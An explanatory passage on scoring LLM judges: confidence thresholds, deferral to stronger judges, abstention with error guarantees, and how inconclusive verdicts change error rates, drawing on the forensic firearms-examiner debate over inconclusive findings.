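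Raising the confidence threshold usually makes the accepted verdicts more accurate but lowers coverage. Suppose a weaker judge is right on 95% of the 600 cases where its confidence is highest, 80% of the next 200 and 60% of the last 200. A stronger judge is right on 96%, 85% and 75% of the same groups.

| Cases the cheap judge decides | Its accuracy on those cases | Cases passed on | Overall accuracy |
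| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 85% | 0 | 85% |
| 800 | 91% | 200 | 88% |
| 600 | 95% | 400 | 89% |
| 0 | – | 1,000 | 90% |

Passing on 400 cases achieves most of the possible gain while using the stronger judge for less than half of the total.

The scheme works only if the judge's confidence is lower when it is wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* measures how often a correct verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% would be chance. The figure was 84% on pairs of replies matched for style and 76% in another test. On prose with no reference answer, every LLM judge it tested was confident but close to chance, so a confidence threshold could not filter out those errors.

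Some methods set the threshold to guarantee a maximum error rate. An evaluator runs the judge on cases with known answers. If 10 of the 200 verdicts above some threshold are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8%. Guaranteeing at most 5% therefore requires a stricter threshold. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses this kind of bound and gives uncertain cases a second evaluation before abstaining, which increases coverage. In its tests, the error rate among accepted verdicts never exceeded the target. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the approach to choices among several replies. The judge makes a shortlist that very probably contains the reply people prefer, then picks one or abstains. These guarantees hold only if new cases resemble those used to set the threshold.

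Limiting a judge's authority can help even without a second judge. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a judge that had to pick one of four candidate answers chose correctly on 3 of 30 questions, while a majority vote among the candidates got 6 right. When the judge could overrule the default choice only if the evidence passed a fixed check, the score rose to 8. With only 30 questions, these differences could be due to chance, but they illustrate how a judge that must always decide can do worse than a majority vote without a judge.

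A stronger judge cannot help if two replies are equally good or the criterion is vague. If the case then goes to a person who must name a winner, the label is still forced and costs more to collect. The last judge in the chain therefore also needs a way to report that the case is indeterminate.

### Three error rates from one set of results

Suppose a judge gives 60 correct verdicts, 5 wrong ones and 35 inconclusive ones. Its error rate depends on how the evaluator counts the 35.

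| Treatment of inconclusive results | Calculation | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them in the total but not as errors | 5 / 100 | 5% |
| Leave them out | 5 / 65 | 7.7% |
| Count them as errors | 40 / 100 | 40% |

The first figure is how often a user receives a wrong verdict, the second is how often a definite verdict is wrong, and the third is how often the judge fails to deliver a correct verdict. Each is easy to game if reported alone. A judge can lower the first to zero by never reaching a verdict, the second by deciding only easy cases, and the third by guessing instead of abstaining.

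The table assumes that every case had a correct verdict. If 20 of the 35 inconclusive results were on cases with no correct verdict, the judge handled those correctly too. Its total then rises to 80 correct cases, and the third error rate falls from 40% to 20%.

### The dispute over inconclusive firearms evidence

Forensic scientists have argued about the same scoring problem for years. Firearms examiners compare the marks on bullets or cartridge cases and report an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive finding. US courts consider a method's error rate when deciding whether to admit such evidence. In tests of examiners, researchers know which gun fired each item, so they can easily score identifications and eliminations.

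In *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, Dror and Scurich (2020) argue that an inconclusive finding is an error if the marks were clear enough to support a conclusion. They propose using a panel of independent experts, or the consensus of the examiners in a study, to determine which comparisons are truly inconclusive.

Critics reply that an examiner who reports an inconclusive finding has made no claim about the gun and so cannot be wrong about it. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, add that agreement with a panel measures examiners' consistency rather than their accuracy. They separate whether an examiner followed the method from how well the method distinguishes same-gun from different-gun pairs.

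Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, reanalysed several studies of firearms examiners. They compared four ways to treat inconclusive findings: ignore them, count them as correct, count them as errors or treat them as eliminations. In some regions, they found, examiners reached inconclusive findings more often when the items came from different guns than from the same gun. Laboratory policy may be part of the reason. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 7% of the participants worked under rules that barred them from eliminating a gun based on its individual marks.

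An inconclusive finding can be evidence. If examiners call 20% of same-gun pairs and 50% of different-gun pairs inconclusive, the finding is 2.5 times as likely when the guns differ, which favours the defendant. Excluding inconclusive findings would discard this information, and counting them all as errors would hide which side they favour.

How inconclusive findings are scored matters little when they are rare. In a study of handwriting examiners, 114 of 3,713 decisions wrongly attributed two people's writing to one person, a rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that the total included inconclusive decisions and that the rate without them was 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had reported both rates. The two rates can differ much more in firearms work. According to *Assessing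 the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026), almost half of the responses in one proficiency test were inconclusive.

Swofford and colleagues recommend publishing all results in a table with two rows, for same-source and different-source pairs, and three columns for the possible findings. A benchmark could do the same, with rows for answerable and unanswerable questions and columns for correct replies, wrong replies and "I don't know". Readers could then calculate whichever error rate they need, or the score under any penalty.
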